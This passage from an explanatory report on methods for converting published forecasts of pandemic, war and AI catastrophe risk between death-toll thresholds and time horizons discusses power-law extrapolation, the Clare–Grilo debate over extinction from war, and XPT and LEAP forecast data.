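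The generalised Pareto distribution is another alternative. For a toll x above a cut-off u, it gives

P(at least x) = P(at least u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. Both probabilities are for a single event. Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, use it for floods, storms and heatwaves in the European Union, and explain its appeal: for a wide class of distributions, whatever happens below the cut-off, the part above a high enough cut-off looks approximately like this.

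If ξ is positive, the curve is shallow just above the cut-off and then straightens into a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the probability of larger tolls falls exponentially, much faster than under any power law. If ξ is negative, there is a maximum possible toll. Marani and colleagues' exponent of 0.71 and Cirillo and Taleb's of 0.62 both come from generalised Pareto fits with positive ξ, so they describe the curve far above the cut-off but are too steep just above it.

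The choice between Cirillo and Taleb's full formula and their α alone matters at a threshold of a million deaths, which is only five times their cut-off. The full formula converts the superforecasters' 4% to 38%, while α alone converts it to 46%. At a threshold of 10% of humanity, both methods give 1.0%.

Cirillo and Taleb also adjust for the fact that no disease can kill more people than are alive. They stretch the scale of death tolls so that a toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite, then fit the distribution on that scale. The adjustment turns a toll of 10% of humanity into 10.5%, so it hardly affects the conversions here, but it is crucial for tolls near extinction.

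### Multiplying by a conditional probability

The third method does not need a curve. It extends the relation between catastrophe and extinction to any two thresholds:

P(larger) = P(smaller) × P(larger, given smaller)

1. Take the published probability of the smaller disaster.
2. Ask the same panel how likely the larger disaster is if the smaller one happens by the same date, or estimate this with a model.
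3. Multiply the two.

Suppose a panel gives a 4% probability that a catastrophe kills more than 1% of humanity, and thinks one in five of those catastrophes would kill more than 10%. Multiplying 4% by one fifth gives a 0.8% probability of a death toll above 10%. This formula is exact, so the only assumption is that both estimates apply to the same hazard, date and conditions.

The second number must also refer to the whole period, not to each event. Suppose there is a 59% chance of at least one pandemic above a million deaths, and one such pandemic in ten kills more than 10 million people. Multiplying the two gives 5.9%, which is too low because it ignores the chance of several pandemics. The correct method is to multiply the event rate, 0.90, by a tenth. This gives a rate of 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of 8.6%.

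Clancy's report on whether faster science is worth the added danger from engineered pandemics estimates what share of pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity would kill more than 10%. Clancy converted the XPT's answers into yearly rates of pandemics above the 1% threshold. For the superforecasters, these were 0.04% a year until 2038 and 0.08% a year afterwards. Clancy then found the share that would make these rates match each group's probability of a catastrophe by 2100. It was 16% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts. The experts' figure excludes pandemics that cause extinction, and including them raises it to about 15% from 2037 onwards.

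These shares are lower than the panels' answers suggest. Dividing the figures Clancy quotes gives 21% for superforecasters (0.85% out of 4%) and 39% for experts (4% out of 10.25%). Clancy's shares are lower mainly because Clancy keeps the higher yearly rate until 2100, to avoid understating the danger, although both groups' answers imply a lower rate after 2050. This more than doubles the experts' expected number of pandemics, so a smaller share of them has to become catastrophes to match the same total. Multiplying the experts' 10.25% by Clancy's 15% would give about 1.5%, less than half the experts' own estimate of 4%. A conditional probability from a model should only be used with that model's own rate for the smaller disaster.

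The second number can also come from historical disasters, but the result depends largely on which ones are counted. Two of Steinhardt's 17 disasters (12%) killed more than 10% of humanity. Both were among the five epidemics on the list, so the share for epidemics is 40%. None of the 11 disasters since 1500 killed more than 10%. Multiplying the superforecasters' 4% by these three shares gives 0.5%, 1.6% and zero.

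Asking the panel avoids this problem and lets forecasters consider factors that smooth curves leave out, such as whether governments would close borders after the first 80 million deaths. But forecasters may find the scenario hard to imagine, and their answer will apply to only one pair of thresholds.

### Which method to use

| Method | Data needed | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Power law through two answers | Two probabilities from one panel, for different thresholds | Gives far too many small disasters; α also picks up any other difference between the two questions |
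| Exponent from history | One probability, and a record of comparable disasters | α depends on the cut-off, on what counts as one event, and on a few very large disasters; the next disaster may have no precedent |
| Conditional probability | One probability, and the chance that the smaller disaster becomes the larger one | Covers only one pair of thresholds; goes wrong if the two numbers rest on different assumptions |

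The power law is the best choice for estimating a probability between two thresholds that a panel has already forecast, because those two forecasts limit the error. It cannot use a forecast of zero, since zero has no logarithm, so it doesn't work for the XPT biorisk experts' forecasts of bioweapon attacks causing more than 100,000 deaths. Their median forecast was zero for attacks by states and for attacks by other groups.

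If a forecast gives a probability for only one death toll, an exponent estimated from historical data is reasonable for converting it to thresholds within a factor of about ten. Trying several exponents is better than relying on one, and for epidemics a range of 0.5 to 0.9 would cover most of the uncertainty in Cirillo and Taleb's estimate. Conditional probabilities are most useful where the curve relating probability to death toll is likely to change shape, as it may when a disaster approaches extinction.

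For death tolls far below the lowest one the panel forecast, a curve is safer than a straight line. With a curve, the superforecasters' 4% implies a chance of a little under 40% that an engineered pathogen will kill more than a million people by 2100. Asking the panel one more question would be more useful than any of these conversions.

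## Can figures for smaller disasters be extended to human extinction?

A power law gives some probability to disasters of any size, so anyone with a tail index and a count of past attacks or wars can calculate a probability of human extinction. Several researchers have done this because human extinction has no precedents. For war alone, two of their estimates differ by a factor of about two billion, mostly because they make different assumptions about disasters larger than any on record.

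### From one death to five billion

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made three rough estimates of the chance that bioweapons wipe out humanity. For one of them, which they call a "naive" extrapolation, they assumed one biological attack a year and a tail index of 0.5, which came from earlier research on terrorism with biological and chemical weapons. Starting from a toll of one death, the share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is

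(5 billion)^(−0.5) = 0.000014

They then guessed that a tenth of those attacks would lead to extinction, for example because society broke down afterwards. This gives about a 1 in 700,000 chance each year of extinction from such an attack.

For biological warfare they used an index of 0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They used a rate of one new war every two years, and assumed that bioweapons would be responsible for the deaths in a tenth of the wars that large and that a tenth of those biological wars would end in extinction. That gives a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction per year.

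Together, the two estimates come to about 0.015% between 2022 and 2100. This is close to the 0.01% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100, but the agreement is probably luck, because small changes to the inputs have large effects. Starting from one death assumes that every attack kills somebody, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite records of 66 biocrimes and bioterrorist incidents between 1972 and 2015, only two of which killed anyone. Assuming one deadly attack every 20 years, instead of one a year, would cut the estimate for terrorism by a factor of 20. Raising the tail index from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut it by another factor of nine.

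The estimate also depends on the guess that one in ten attacks that kill at least 5 billion people would cause extinction. Five billion deaths today would leave 3 billion people alive. Extending the power law to 8 billion deaths would imply that 79% of these attacks kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie were right not to extend it that far, but the hardest part of their estimate, the step from 5 billion deaths to extinction, is therefore a guess rather than an extrapolation.

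People extend figures for smaller disasters to extinction because the most extreme events may matter most. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) argued from power laws that most of the expected harm from wars and earthquakes comes from events that kill most people on Earth. This follows whenever the tail index is below 1, because a death toll ten times as high is then less than ten times as rare. However, there are no data on disasters of this size.

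### Clare's estimate for war

The researcher Stephen Clare applied a similar method to war and got a much higher figure. He used a power law fitted by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which gives any war with more than 1,000 battle deaths a 3-in-10,000 chance of reaching 8 billion. Clare doubled this to 6 in 10,000 because wars also kill civilians.

If wars keep breaking out once every two years, 38 or 39 will begin in the 77 years to 2100, and the chance that at least one causes extinction is about 2.3%. Clare thought it more likely that the long peace between great powers since 1945 reflects a real change. For that case, he assumed that wars would be 80% rarer and each half as likely to grow to extinction level, which lowers the chance to about 0.23%. He gave the first case a weight of 35% and the second 65%, for a combined chance of 0.95% by 2100, or 0.0124% a year.

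Extending the curve this far makes sense if large wars are small wars that happened to continue. According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, Braumoeller believed this and thought that only chance separates a small war from a huge one. Leaders hate to lose, so they make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable at the time but can together end in a catastrophe nobody intended.

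Clare doubted this part of the argument because he found it hard to imagine how the Second World War could have kept escalating until it killed every Australian farmer. Five Samotsvety forecasters who discussed his estimate shared his doubt and put the chance of an extinction-level war at 0.1%, about a tenth of his figure.

### Grilo's reply

Vasco Grilo, who has published many estimates of extinction risk, thought Clare's figure was too high by far more than that. Under a power law, a disaster that kills 800 million people has the same chance of reaching 8 billion deaths as one that kills 8 billion has of reaching 80 billion. Far fewer than 80 billion people are alive, so the true curve must at some point fall faster than a power law.

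Grilo took the Correlates of War project's counts of combatants killed in each year from 1816 to 2014 and assumed that an equal number of civilians died. By this measure, war killed 0.3% of the world's population in the worst year. He then fitted 111 kinds of curve to the deadliest 10% of years and used each curve to calculate the annual probability that war kills everyone.

| Curve or average | Annual probability of extinction from war |
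|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0122%, or 1 in 8,200 |
| Generalised Pareto | Zero |
| Median of the 100 best-fitting curves | 1 in 16 trillion |
| Mean of the same 100 curves | 0.132%, or 1 in 760 |

Grilo's preferred estimate is 1 in 16 trillion. The generalised Pareto distribution gives exactly zero because its best-fitting version has a maximum death toll smaller than the human population.

All these results come from the same 20 or so years, and most of the 100 curves fit those years almost equally well. Twelve of the years fall in the two world wars, so the curves depend largely on two events. Clauset, whose study of wars supplied one of the tail indices used earlier, called such calculations fun but not science. He warned Grilo that the extreme end of a sample varies most by chance. The data can therefore seem to bend downwards even when the true curve is a straight power law.

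Using the mean instead of the median raises the estimate by a factor of 20 billion. Grilo preferred the median because a few high estimates dominate a mean and make the very low ones irrelevant. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if we can't tell from the data which curve is right, the correct probability is close to the mean.

Greenblatt's argument is stronger. The curves are competing models of the same risk, so the overall probability is an average of their estimates, weighted by how likely each curve is to be correct. Someone who is only 1% confident in Clare's power law, which gives 0.0124% a year, must therefore put the annual probability of extinction at 0.000124% or more, about 20 million times Grilo's estimate. But the 100 curves don't necessarily deserve equal weight. Weighting them equally gives a mean of 0.132% a year, which would imply a nearly 10% chance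 of extinction by 2100.

Clare conceded that his estimate was probably too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, and that he should have allowed for other curves. He was particularly impressed by Grilo's argument that an annual risk as high as Clare's requires, in Grilo's fits, at least a 14.8% chance that a war that kills a tenth of humanity in a year will kill everyone. The superforecasters' medians in the XPT imply only about a 2% chance that a nuclear catastrophe will lead to extinction.

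But Clare thought Grilo had gone much too far the other way. Sixteen trillion years is more than a thousand times the age of the universe, and Clare found that hard to reconcile with a world that has over 12,000 nuclear warheads. He also argued that globalisation and new weapons had made much larger wars possible by 1939, and that technology has probably done so again since. If so, the wars of the 19th century are a poor guide to how large future wars could be.

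Grilo answered that the share of humanity killed in conflicts shows no clear trend since 1400. He also stressed that his figure was a starting point based on history, to which people should add what they know about modern weapons. But if those weapons make a different kind of war possible, they could account for nearly all of the risk, and the starting point would be of little use.

### Deaths per year or deaths per war

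Most researchers count the deaths in each war, as Clare did. Grilo counted deaths per year because births replace some of the dead. A war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not cause extinction if enough children were born in the meantime. The world's population grew by about 2% during the First World War and 5% during the Second.

Clare objected that the years of a single war are not independent of one another. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) illustrates this problem with an example from finance. A one-day fall of 10% in the Nasdaq share index happens about once every four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in 4 million years. Crashes of that size have happened many times in recent decades, because one large loss makes another more likely. Looking only at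 single days hides this, because it splits one large crash into several smaller falls.

Counting by year can also miss an extinction. If a war killed 90% of the remaining population each year for ten years, about one of 8 billion people would be left, but no single year would reach the 100% loss that Grilo's test requires.

Still, this choice explains little of the two-billion-fold gap between Grilo's and Clare's estimates. When Grilo used a power law with annual deaths, he got 0.0122%, almost exactly Clare's figure. This overstates their agreement, because Clare's figure includes a discount for the long peace and would otherwise be about 0.03%, but that is still only two or three times Grilo's result.

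### How much does the population cap matter?

Grilo is right that the death toll can't exceed the population, but this limit alone doesn't produce such small probabilities. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, adjusted for the limit in a study of 565 conflicts since AD 1, five years before they did the same for epidemics. If a disaster kills a share s of a population of N people, their adjustment replaces the death toll with a stretched toll of approximately

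−N × ln(1 − s)

For small disasters, the stretched toll is almost the same as the real toll. It is 4.6 times N if 99% of people die, and 14.3 times N if only 5,000 of 8 billion people survive. A power law on the stretched scale can extend indefinitely without implying more deaths than there are people.

The deadliest conflict in the data, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19% of humanity over most of a century. At 19%, the actual and adjusted death tolls are still close, so we can't tell from past wars whether the adjustment is correct.

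Their figures give an estimate of the cap's effect. Wars that killed as large a share of the world's population as 50 million people would be today have begun about once every 104 years, and the tail index is 0.63. An ordinary power law then gives an annual probability of about 0.04% for a war that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The stretched scale lowers this to about 0.008%. Using actual death tolls instead of scaling older wars up to today's population gives about 0.002%.

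The cap therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of about five, which leaves it close to Clare's figure and more than a billion times Grilo's. Grilo's probabilities are so low because the curves behind them start to fall steeply at death tolls not far above that of the worst year on record, which would leave more than 99% of humanity alive. War deaths might follow that pattern, but the size of the population is no reason to think they do.

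### Counting survivors instead of deaths

The share of people killed is a poor measure of disasters close to extinction. In a population of 8 billion, a disaster that killed 99% would leave 80 million survivors, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,000. But their death tolls, 7.92 billion and just under 8 billion, are almost identical on an exceedance curve. With a tail index of 0.71, an ordinary power law therefore implies that more than 99% of the disasters that kill at least 99% of humanity also kill at least 99.9999%.

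In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez's best guess, by contrast, is that eventual extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000. At that point, trouble growing food or a natural disaster could kill the remaining groups. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors, a thousand times the upper end of that range.

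In another analysis, Grilo measured a disaster's severity by dividing the population before it by the population after it. Killing 99% of humanity gives a ratio of 100, and killing 99.9999% gives a ratio of a million. He assumed that this ratio follows a power law and fitted that law to the XPT superforecasters' estimates for all causes, 9.05% for a catastrophe and 1% for extinction. The fit gave a tail index of 0.153, so each tenfold fall in the number of survivors makes a disaster only 1.4 times less likely.

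This ratio works badly for smaller disasters because it barely changes with their size. It is 1.01 if 1% of humanity dies and 1.11 if 10% dies. Grilo's fitted curve also implies that half of all disasters that kill a tenth of humanity go on to kill 99%, which is very hard to believe.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who studies existential risk, objected that Grilo's result depended mostly on the choice of a power law. That choice makes very large disasters rare before any evidence about them is considered. It even makes literal extinction impossible, because the ratio of starting population to survivors is infinite when no one survives. Grilo replied that a flatter curve would be worse. If every tenfold fall in survivors were equally likely, a disaster that killed between 99.99% and 99.999% of humanity would be as probable as one that killed between 90% and 99%.

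Cirillo and Taleb's stretched toll avoids the main weakness of both scales. It is the population multiplied by the logarithm of Grilo's ratio. It behaves like a count of deaths when few people die, and depends almost entirely on the number of survivors when few people are left.

### Dragon kings

Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that the largest events are sometimes bigger than a power law predicts. Sornette calls these events "dragon kings" and says they come from processes that don't operate in smaller events, often feedback that makes a large event even larger. For example, Paris is several times larger than the power law for other French cities predicts. Sornette attributes this to centuries of centralised government.

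This is a reason to doubt any extrapolation, but it is weak evidence about death tolls. Sornette's six examples include cities, earthquakes and epileptic seizures, but no disasters measured by deaths. He lists wars among the things that follow an ordinary power law, with an index of about 0.4. In *Dragon-kings*, Sornette and Ouillon (2012) report clear evidence of dragon kings in many systems, but call the subject "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. An unusually large event may also be just random variation in the sample. In *Black swans or dragon kings?*, Janczura and Weron (2011) developed a statistical test to distinguish dragon kings from such variation, but no test can be run on human extinction because it has never happened.

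The argument for dragon kings therefore has to come from theory. Cotton-Barratt didn't think Grilo's numbers were crazy for the world as it is now, but he thought that almost all extinction risk in any year comes from powerful new technology, which could kill people in a way that no earlier disaster did. For example, a pathogen engineered to kill everyone would be a different kind of event from an ordinary epidemic that spread further.

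Another of Grilo's critics used human height to show that a curve can badly underestimate extremes when a separate process causes some of them. Men average about 172 cm, with a standard deviation of about 8 cm. If heights followed a bell curve, only about one man in a billion billion would reach 242 cm. Several people born since 1980 have grown taller than that, usually because a pituitary disorder kept them growing. Grilo replied that his method would avoid this error because it uses the most extreme cases on record. That helps only if the record already includes cases caused by the separate process.

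Greenblatt made a similar point about asteroids. Someone extrapolating from asteroid deaths over the past 200 years would conclude that an impact had almost no chance of killing a billion people, and we know better only because of evidence from geology and astronomy. Grilo replied that wars have come much closer to causing extinction in that time than asteroids have. In the worst year for each, war killed about one person in 300 and asteroids killed fewer than one in 10 million. This is a fair reply, but using war deaths to estimate the risk of extinction still requires extrapolating far beyond the worst year on record.

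### Testing the method on the XPT

Forecasters in the XPT estimated the probability that a pathogen would kill 1% of humanity, kill 10%, and cause extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors), so we can extrapolate from the first two estimates and compare the result with the third. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' estimates for 1% and 10% give a tail index of about 0.7. At that rate, going from 10% of humanity to all of it lowers the probability from 0.8% to 0.16%, which is 16 times the 0.01% they actually gave for extinction.

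The table also shows the prediction on Cirillo and Taleb's stretched scale, where the toll rises by a factor of 10.5 between 1% and 10% of the population, and by a factor of 136 between 10% and extinction.

| Panel and pathogen | Median for 10% of humanity | Extinction: ordinary power law | Extinction: stretched scale | Extinction: actual median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, engineered | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.027% | 0.01% |
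| Superforecasters, natural | 1% | 0.27% | 0.066% | 0.0018% |
| Biorisk experts, engineered | 3% | 0.85% | 0.22% | 1% |
| Biorisk experts, natural | 0.85% | 0.086% | 0.007% | 0.01% |

For the superforecasters' answers on engineered pathogens, the stretched scale reduces the error from a factor of 16 to a factor of less than 3. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from counting deaths instead of survivors, and we can explain that part without assuming the superforecasters had a special reason to think extinction unlikely. They probably did have one for natural pathogens, which would have difficulty reaching isolated groups, since even the stretched scale gives a figure 37 times too high.

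By contrast, the experts' 1% estimate for engineered pathogens is slightly above the ordinary power law's prediction and nearly five times the stretched prediction. An estimate this high would make sense if they expected someone to design a pathogen to kill everyone, which would be a dragon king. But there were only seven experts, so one or two of them could have produced this result.

The test compares some of the forecasters' opinions with others, so it doesn't show whether 0.16% or 0.01% is closer to the true risk. A forecaster who is wrong about extinction may still be right about smaller disasters. If the test had used the superforecasters' median from before the tournament, roughly 0.1%, the ordinary power law would have looked quite accurate.

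When only a panel's forecasts for 1% and 10% of humanity are available, the stretched scale is a better starting point than an ordinary power law. It comes closer to the actual answer in three cases out of four in the table. The next step is to consider how the hazard would reach the last few thousand people, which could easily change the estimate by another factor of ten or more in either direction.

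## How is a probability converted from one time horizon to another?

Converting a probability to another time horizon requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over the years. The usual method spreads it evenly, which works fairly well for nuclear war and for all catastrophes taken together, but badly for AI, because forecasters see much less danger from AI in the next few years than later. As when converting between death tolls, the rest of the question must stay the same.

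### A constant annual risk

If the risk is the same every year, the chance of escaping the event for n years is (1 − annual risk)^n. A forecast of p over n years puts that chance at 1 − p. Setting the two equal and solving gives

annual risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

and the probability over any other period, of m years, is

1 − (1 − annual risk)^m

Aird (2020) collected published estimates of existential risk in a public database, and one copy of it has extra columns that apply these formulas. The estimates in the table come from Ord, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher John Leslie and the 2008 Oxford conference survey.

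| Source | Estimate | Years covered | Annual risk | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | 50% | 97 | 0.71% | 51% |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | 19% | 92 | 0.23% | 20% |
| Ord, 2020 | 17% | 100 | 0.19% | 17% |
| Leslie, 1996 | 30% | 500 | 0.07% | 7% |

Leslie's 30% implies less than a third of the annual risk implied by the Oxford survey's 19%, but only if Leslie thought every century equally dangerous. Someone who expected nearly all the danger in the first century would put the risk for that century close to 30%, rather than the 7% that equal risk implies.

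The database also includes Nick Bostrom's estimate of at least 25%, which has no end date, so the spreadsheet shows an error. The formulas also can't correct for differences in definition. Rees's estimate concerns the survival of our present civilisation, the Oxford survey's concerns extinction, and Ord's concerns existential catastrophe.

### Counting past events

Forecasters can also estimate an annual risk from past events. Samotsvety counted four pandemics in the past 100 years that met its threshold of a million deaths in one year, which were the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. That is an annual risk of 4%, which converts to 1 − 0.96^10, or 33.5%, over ten years. The group's own forecast was lower, at 22%, partly because of better treatments and the lessons of COVID-19.

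The formula assumes that each year is independent of the last, but the second year of a pandemic is mostly a consequence of the first. Counting all 12 years that passed Samotsvety's population-share threshold would make the annual risk 12%, or 72% over ten years, more than twice the other figure. But those years came in only four runs, so eight of them followed a year that had also passed it.

It is therefore better to count the starts of pandemics. A new run of pandemic years can begin only when none is under way, which leaves about 88 years out of 100 in which one could start. Four starts in 88 years is 4.5% a year, or 37% over ten years, but this applies only if the forecast begins in a year without a pandemic. One Samotsvety forecaster dealt with the same problem for war by using data from 1400 to 2000, and found that 21.5% of years below the threshold had a year above it in the following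 decade.

The formula also helps check a model against the past. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated a 0.7% chance per decade of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859. Samotsvety points out that this implies only an 11% chance of one in 165 years, so either the 1859 storm was an unlikely event or the estimate is too low.

### Testing the formula on the XPT

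The XPT's participants gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, so we can fit a constant annual risk to their answer for 2100 and check whether it reproduces the other two. The tournament finished in late 2022, about 8 years before the end of 2030, 28 before the end of 2050 and 78 before the end of 2100. The actual medians in the table come from Hadshar.

| Catastrophe and group | 2030: constant risk | 2030: actual | 2050: constant risk | 2050: actual | 2100: actual |
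|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.22% | 0.01% | 0.77% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI, experts | 1.3% | 0.35% | 4.5% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.42% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Other natural causes, superforecasters | 0.005% | 0.0026% | 0.018% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| All causes, superforecasters | 0.97% | 0.85% | 3.3% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

For AI, converting the superforecasters' 2.13% by 2100 to a 2030 horizon gives 0.22%, about 20 times their actual forecast of 0.01%. The same formula almost exactly matches their forecast for 2050. Extending their 2030 forecast to 2100 gives 0.1%, about a twentieth of their actual forecast for that year.

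This is probably because many forecasters doubted that AI would be capable enough by 2030 to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar lists this as one of the two main points of argument in the tournament. Nuclear weapons already exist, and the formula differs from the superforecasters' answers about them by only about a fifth. Its error is slightly smaller for all causes together, because AI risk rises over time while nuclear risk eventually falls, and the two trends partly cancel out.

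Other forecasters expect the risk from AI to come early. In 2024, a Samotsvety forecaster cited Metaculus figures giving a 5% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, with half of such catastrophes happening by 2035. That implies a 2.5% chance by 2035, whereas a constant annual risk would give about 0.7%. So the formula's error for AI can go in either direction, depending on whose forecast we convert.

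The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* notes that the next XPT questions resolve in 2030. If no catastrophe has happened by then, forecasts of 0.01% and 0.22% will look almost equally accurate, so the results won't show which spread of AI risk over time was right.

### A separate rate for each interval

When a panel has answered for several dates, there is no need to assume that the risk is constant throughout. Suppose the probability is p₁ by year t₁ and p₂ by a later year t₂. The chances of escape in successive periods multiply, so the chance of getting through the years between is (1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁), and the average hazard rate is

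h = −ln[(1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)] / (t₂ − t₁)

For the superforecasters' AI forecasts for 2030 and 2050, the fraction is 0.9927/0.9999. The negative of its natural logarithm is 0.0072, and dividing that by 20 years gives a rate of 0.036% a year.

The next table applies this to the XPT and to LEAP's 2026 survey, conducted about four and a half years before the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 were 0.08%, 1% and 2% with slow AI progress, and 1%, 5% and 10% with rapid progress.

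| Panel and catastrophe | Per year to 2030 | Per year, 2030–2050 | Per year, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, AI | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| XPT AI experts, AI | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| XPT superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| LEAP experts, AI, slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| LEAP experts, AI, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

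In four of the five rows, the annual risk peaks between 2030 and 2050. If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's experts estimate about the same annual risk before 2030 as in the following 20 years, and half as much after 2050. Which of the first two periods has the higher annual risk depends on what "by 2030" means. If it means the start of 2030, the first period lasts only three and a half years and its annual risk rises to 0.29%.

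LEAP's medians for 2100 are five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, while the annual risk before 2030 is 12 times higher. The larger difference before 2030 makes sense because the scenarios describe how far AI has advanced by then. Most of the extra risk in the rapid scenario probably comes in the last year or two before 2030, which an average over the whole period doesn't show.

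Rates for each interval also make it easier to compare surveys from different years. An XPT forecast for 2050 covers 28 years and a LEAP forecast covers fewer than 25, but both panels' rates for 2030 to 2050 cover the same 20 years. For those years, the XPT's AI experts estimated a slightly higher annual risk than LEAP's experts did even assuming rapid progress. The difference may only reflect who was on the panels, since just 30 AI experts answered the XPT's question.

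The probability for a date between two forecasts can be estimated by extending the earlier forecast at the average rate between them. For example, LEAP's forecast of 1% by 2030 with rapid progress becomes 3% by 2040. This estimate can't be far off, because any answer consistent with both forecasts must lie between the earlier 1% and the later 5%.

Each threshold needs its own annual rates. In the superforecasters' forecasts, the annual risk of an AI catastrophe falls by about a fifth from 2030–2050 to 2050–2100, but the annual risk of extinction from AI rises nearly fivefold, from 0.0015% to 0.007%. They may have thought that an AI able to kill everyone would take longer to arrive than one able to kill a tenth of humanity.

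LEAP's forecasts of a less severe harm event fit a constant risk much better. The experts gave the event a 62% probability, and put a quarter of that before 2031 and half before 2035, or about 16% and 31%. A constant risk fitted to the 62% gives 19% and 31% for the same dates. Existing AI systems could already cause 50 deaths, so forecasters had less reason to expect a delay.

### Risks that step up or die away

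An interval rate is an average, and the true risk may jump partway through the interval. Clancy's yearly pandemic rates jump at the start of a "time of perils", when science makes it much easier to engineer a deadly virus. The XPT had no question about when this period would start, so Clancy worked out which annual risks would match the forecasts for each possible start date.

Clancy first adjusted the forecasts to estimate the risk of an engineered pandemic in a world that still resembles ours, but in which some XPT participants' other expectations had not come true. These participants expected AI to transform the economy, or humanity to go extinct, before 2100. Clancy estimated the chance of either at 3.65% for the superforecasters and 30.1% for the experts, assumed that no pandemic could follow either event, and divided the pandemic forecasts by the chance that neither had happened yet.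 This raised the experts' probability of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100 from 10.25% to 14.6%.

The rest takes three steps.

1. Use the forecast for 2030 to find the annual risk before the time of perils. It is 0.04% for the superforecasters and 0.18% for the experts.
2. Assume a start date after 2030, and carry the lower risk forward to that date.
3. Find the higher annual risk that, applied from the start date to 2050, brings the total up to the forecast for 2050.

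In symbols, if q₀ is the earlier risk, t₁ the start date and P the adjusted probability by 2050, the later risk is

q₁ = 1 − [(1 − P) / (1 − q₀)^(t₁ − 2023)]^(1/(2050 − t₁))

A later start date means a higher risk, because the same total has to fit into fewer years.

| Start of the time of perils | Superforecasters: annual risk afterwards | Experts: annual risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.06% | 0.41% |
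| 2038 (superforecasters) or 2037 (experts) | 0.08% | 0.53% |
| 2045 | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| 2049 | 0.6% | 4.7% |

Clancy chose 2038 and 2037 as the start dates. Moving either date back to 2030, or forward by three years, changes the annual risk by no more than about a quarter. A start in the late 2040s, however, would imply a short period of extreme danger that the forecasters probably didn't have in mind. The choice is sensible, but every row of the table fits the forecasts equally well. Clancy adds that the changes in risk over time are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians.

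Without an adjustment for the chance that the world has completely changed, the experts' annual risk appears to fall to 0.05% after 2050. The adjustment raises that figure to 0.13%, so much of the apparent fall comes from the chance of such a change. This is the weakest part of the method because it assumes that engineered pandemics would be impossible in a transformed world, when AI could make them more likely, as the biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 expected.

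Other risks come from a single transition and largely disappear once it is over. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, treats these transition risks separately from a constant risk, under which the chance of survival decays exponentially. If a transition has a fixed chance q of ending in catastrophe, and any catastrophe follows quickly, then

P(catastrophe by T) = P(transition by T) × q

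Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2040, an 80% chance that it arrives by 2100, and a 5% chance that its arrival leads to catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 3% by 2040 and 4% by 2100. Converting the 4% to a 2040 estimate by assuming a constant annual risk would give only about 0.8%.

The XPT's experts seem to have expected most of the danger from AI to come before 2100. In a survey after the tournament, they assumed that AI able to replace all human labour would exist by 2070, and gave human extinction a 6% chance by 2100 and 7% by 2200. If the annual risk were constant, 6% by 2100 would become 13% by 2200. The superforecasters' probability rose from 1% to 3%, slightly more than a constant risk implies, so they apparently expected the danger to last.

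The further a forecast is extended, the more the result depends on how the risk is assumed to change over time. The superforecasters' 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100 becomes 12% over 1,000 years if the annual risk stays constant, but remains 1% if all the risk comes before 2100. Under the same two assumptions, the experts' 6% becomes 55% or remains 6%.

Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three more elaborate models of the chance that civilisation collapses without recovery within 1,000 years. One includes a time of perils. In another, the world moves at random between several states, one of which is collapse. In the third, the risk depends on how technological capability and governance develop. Sepulveda-Jimenez fitted the models to the XPT's forecasts of extinction by 2100, yet the median probability of collapse ranged from about 1% to 49%. The choice of model accounted for almost all of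 this spread. A forecast for 2100 therefore provides very little information about the risk over the next thousand years.

Even a very low annual risk after the time of perils becomes large over a long enough period. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on one such model, points out that the model assumes a minimum extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. That implies about a 10% chance of extinction over 1,000 years and makes survival for a million years practically impossible.

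### Mixtures of safe and dangerous worlds

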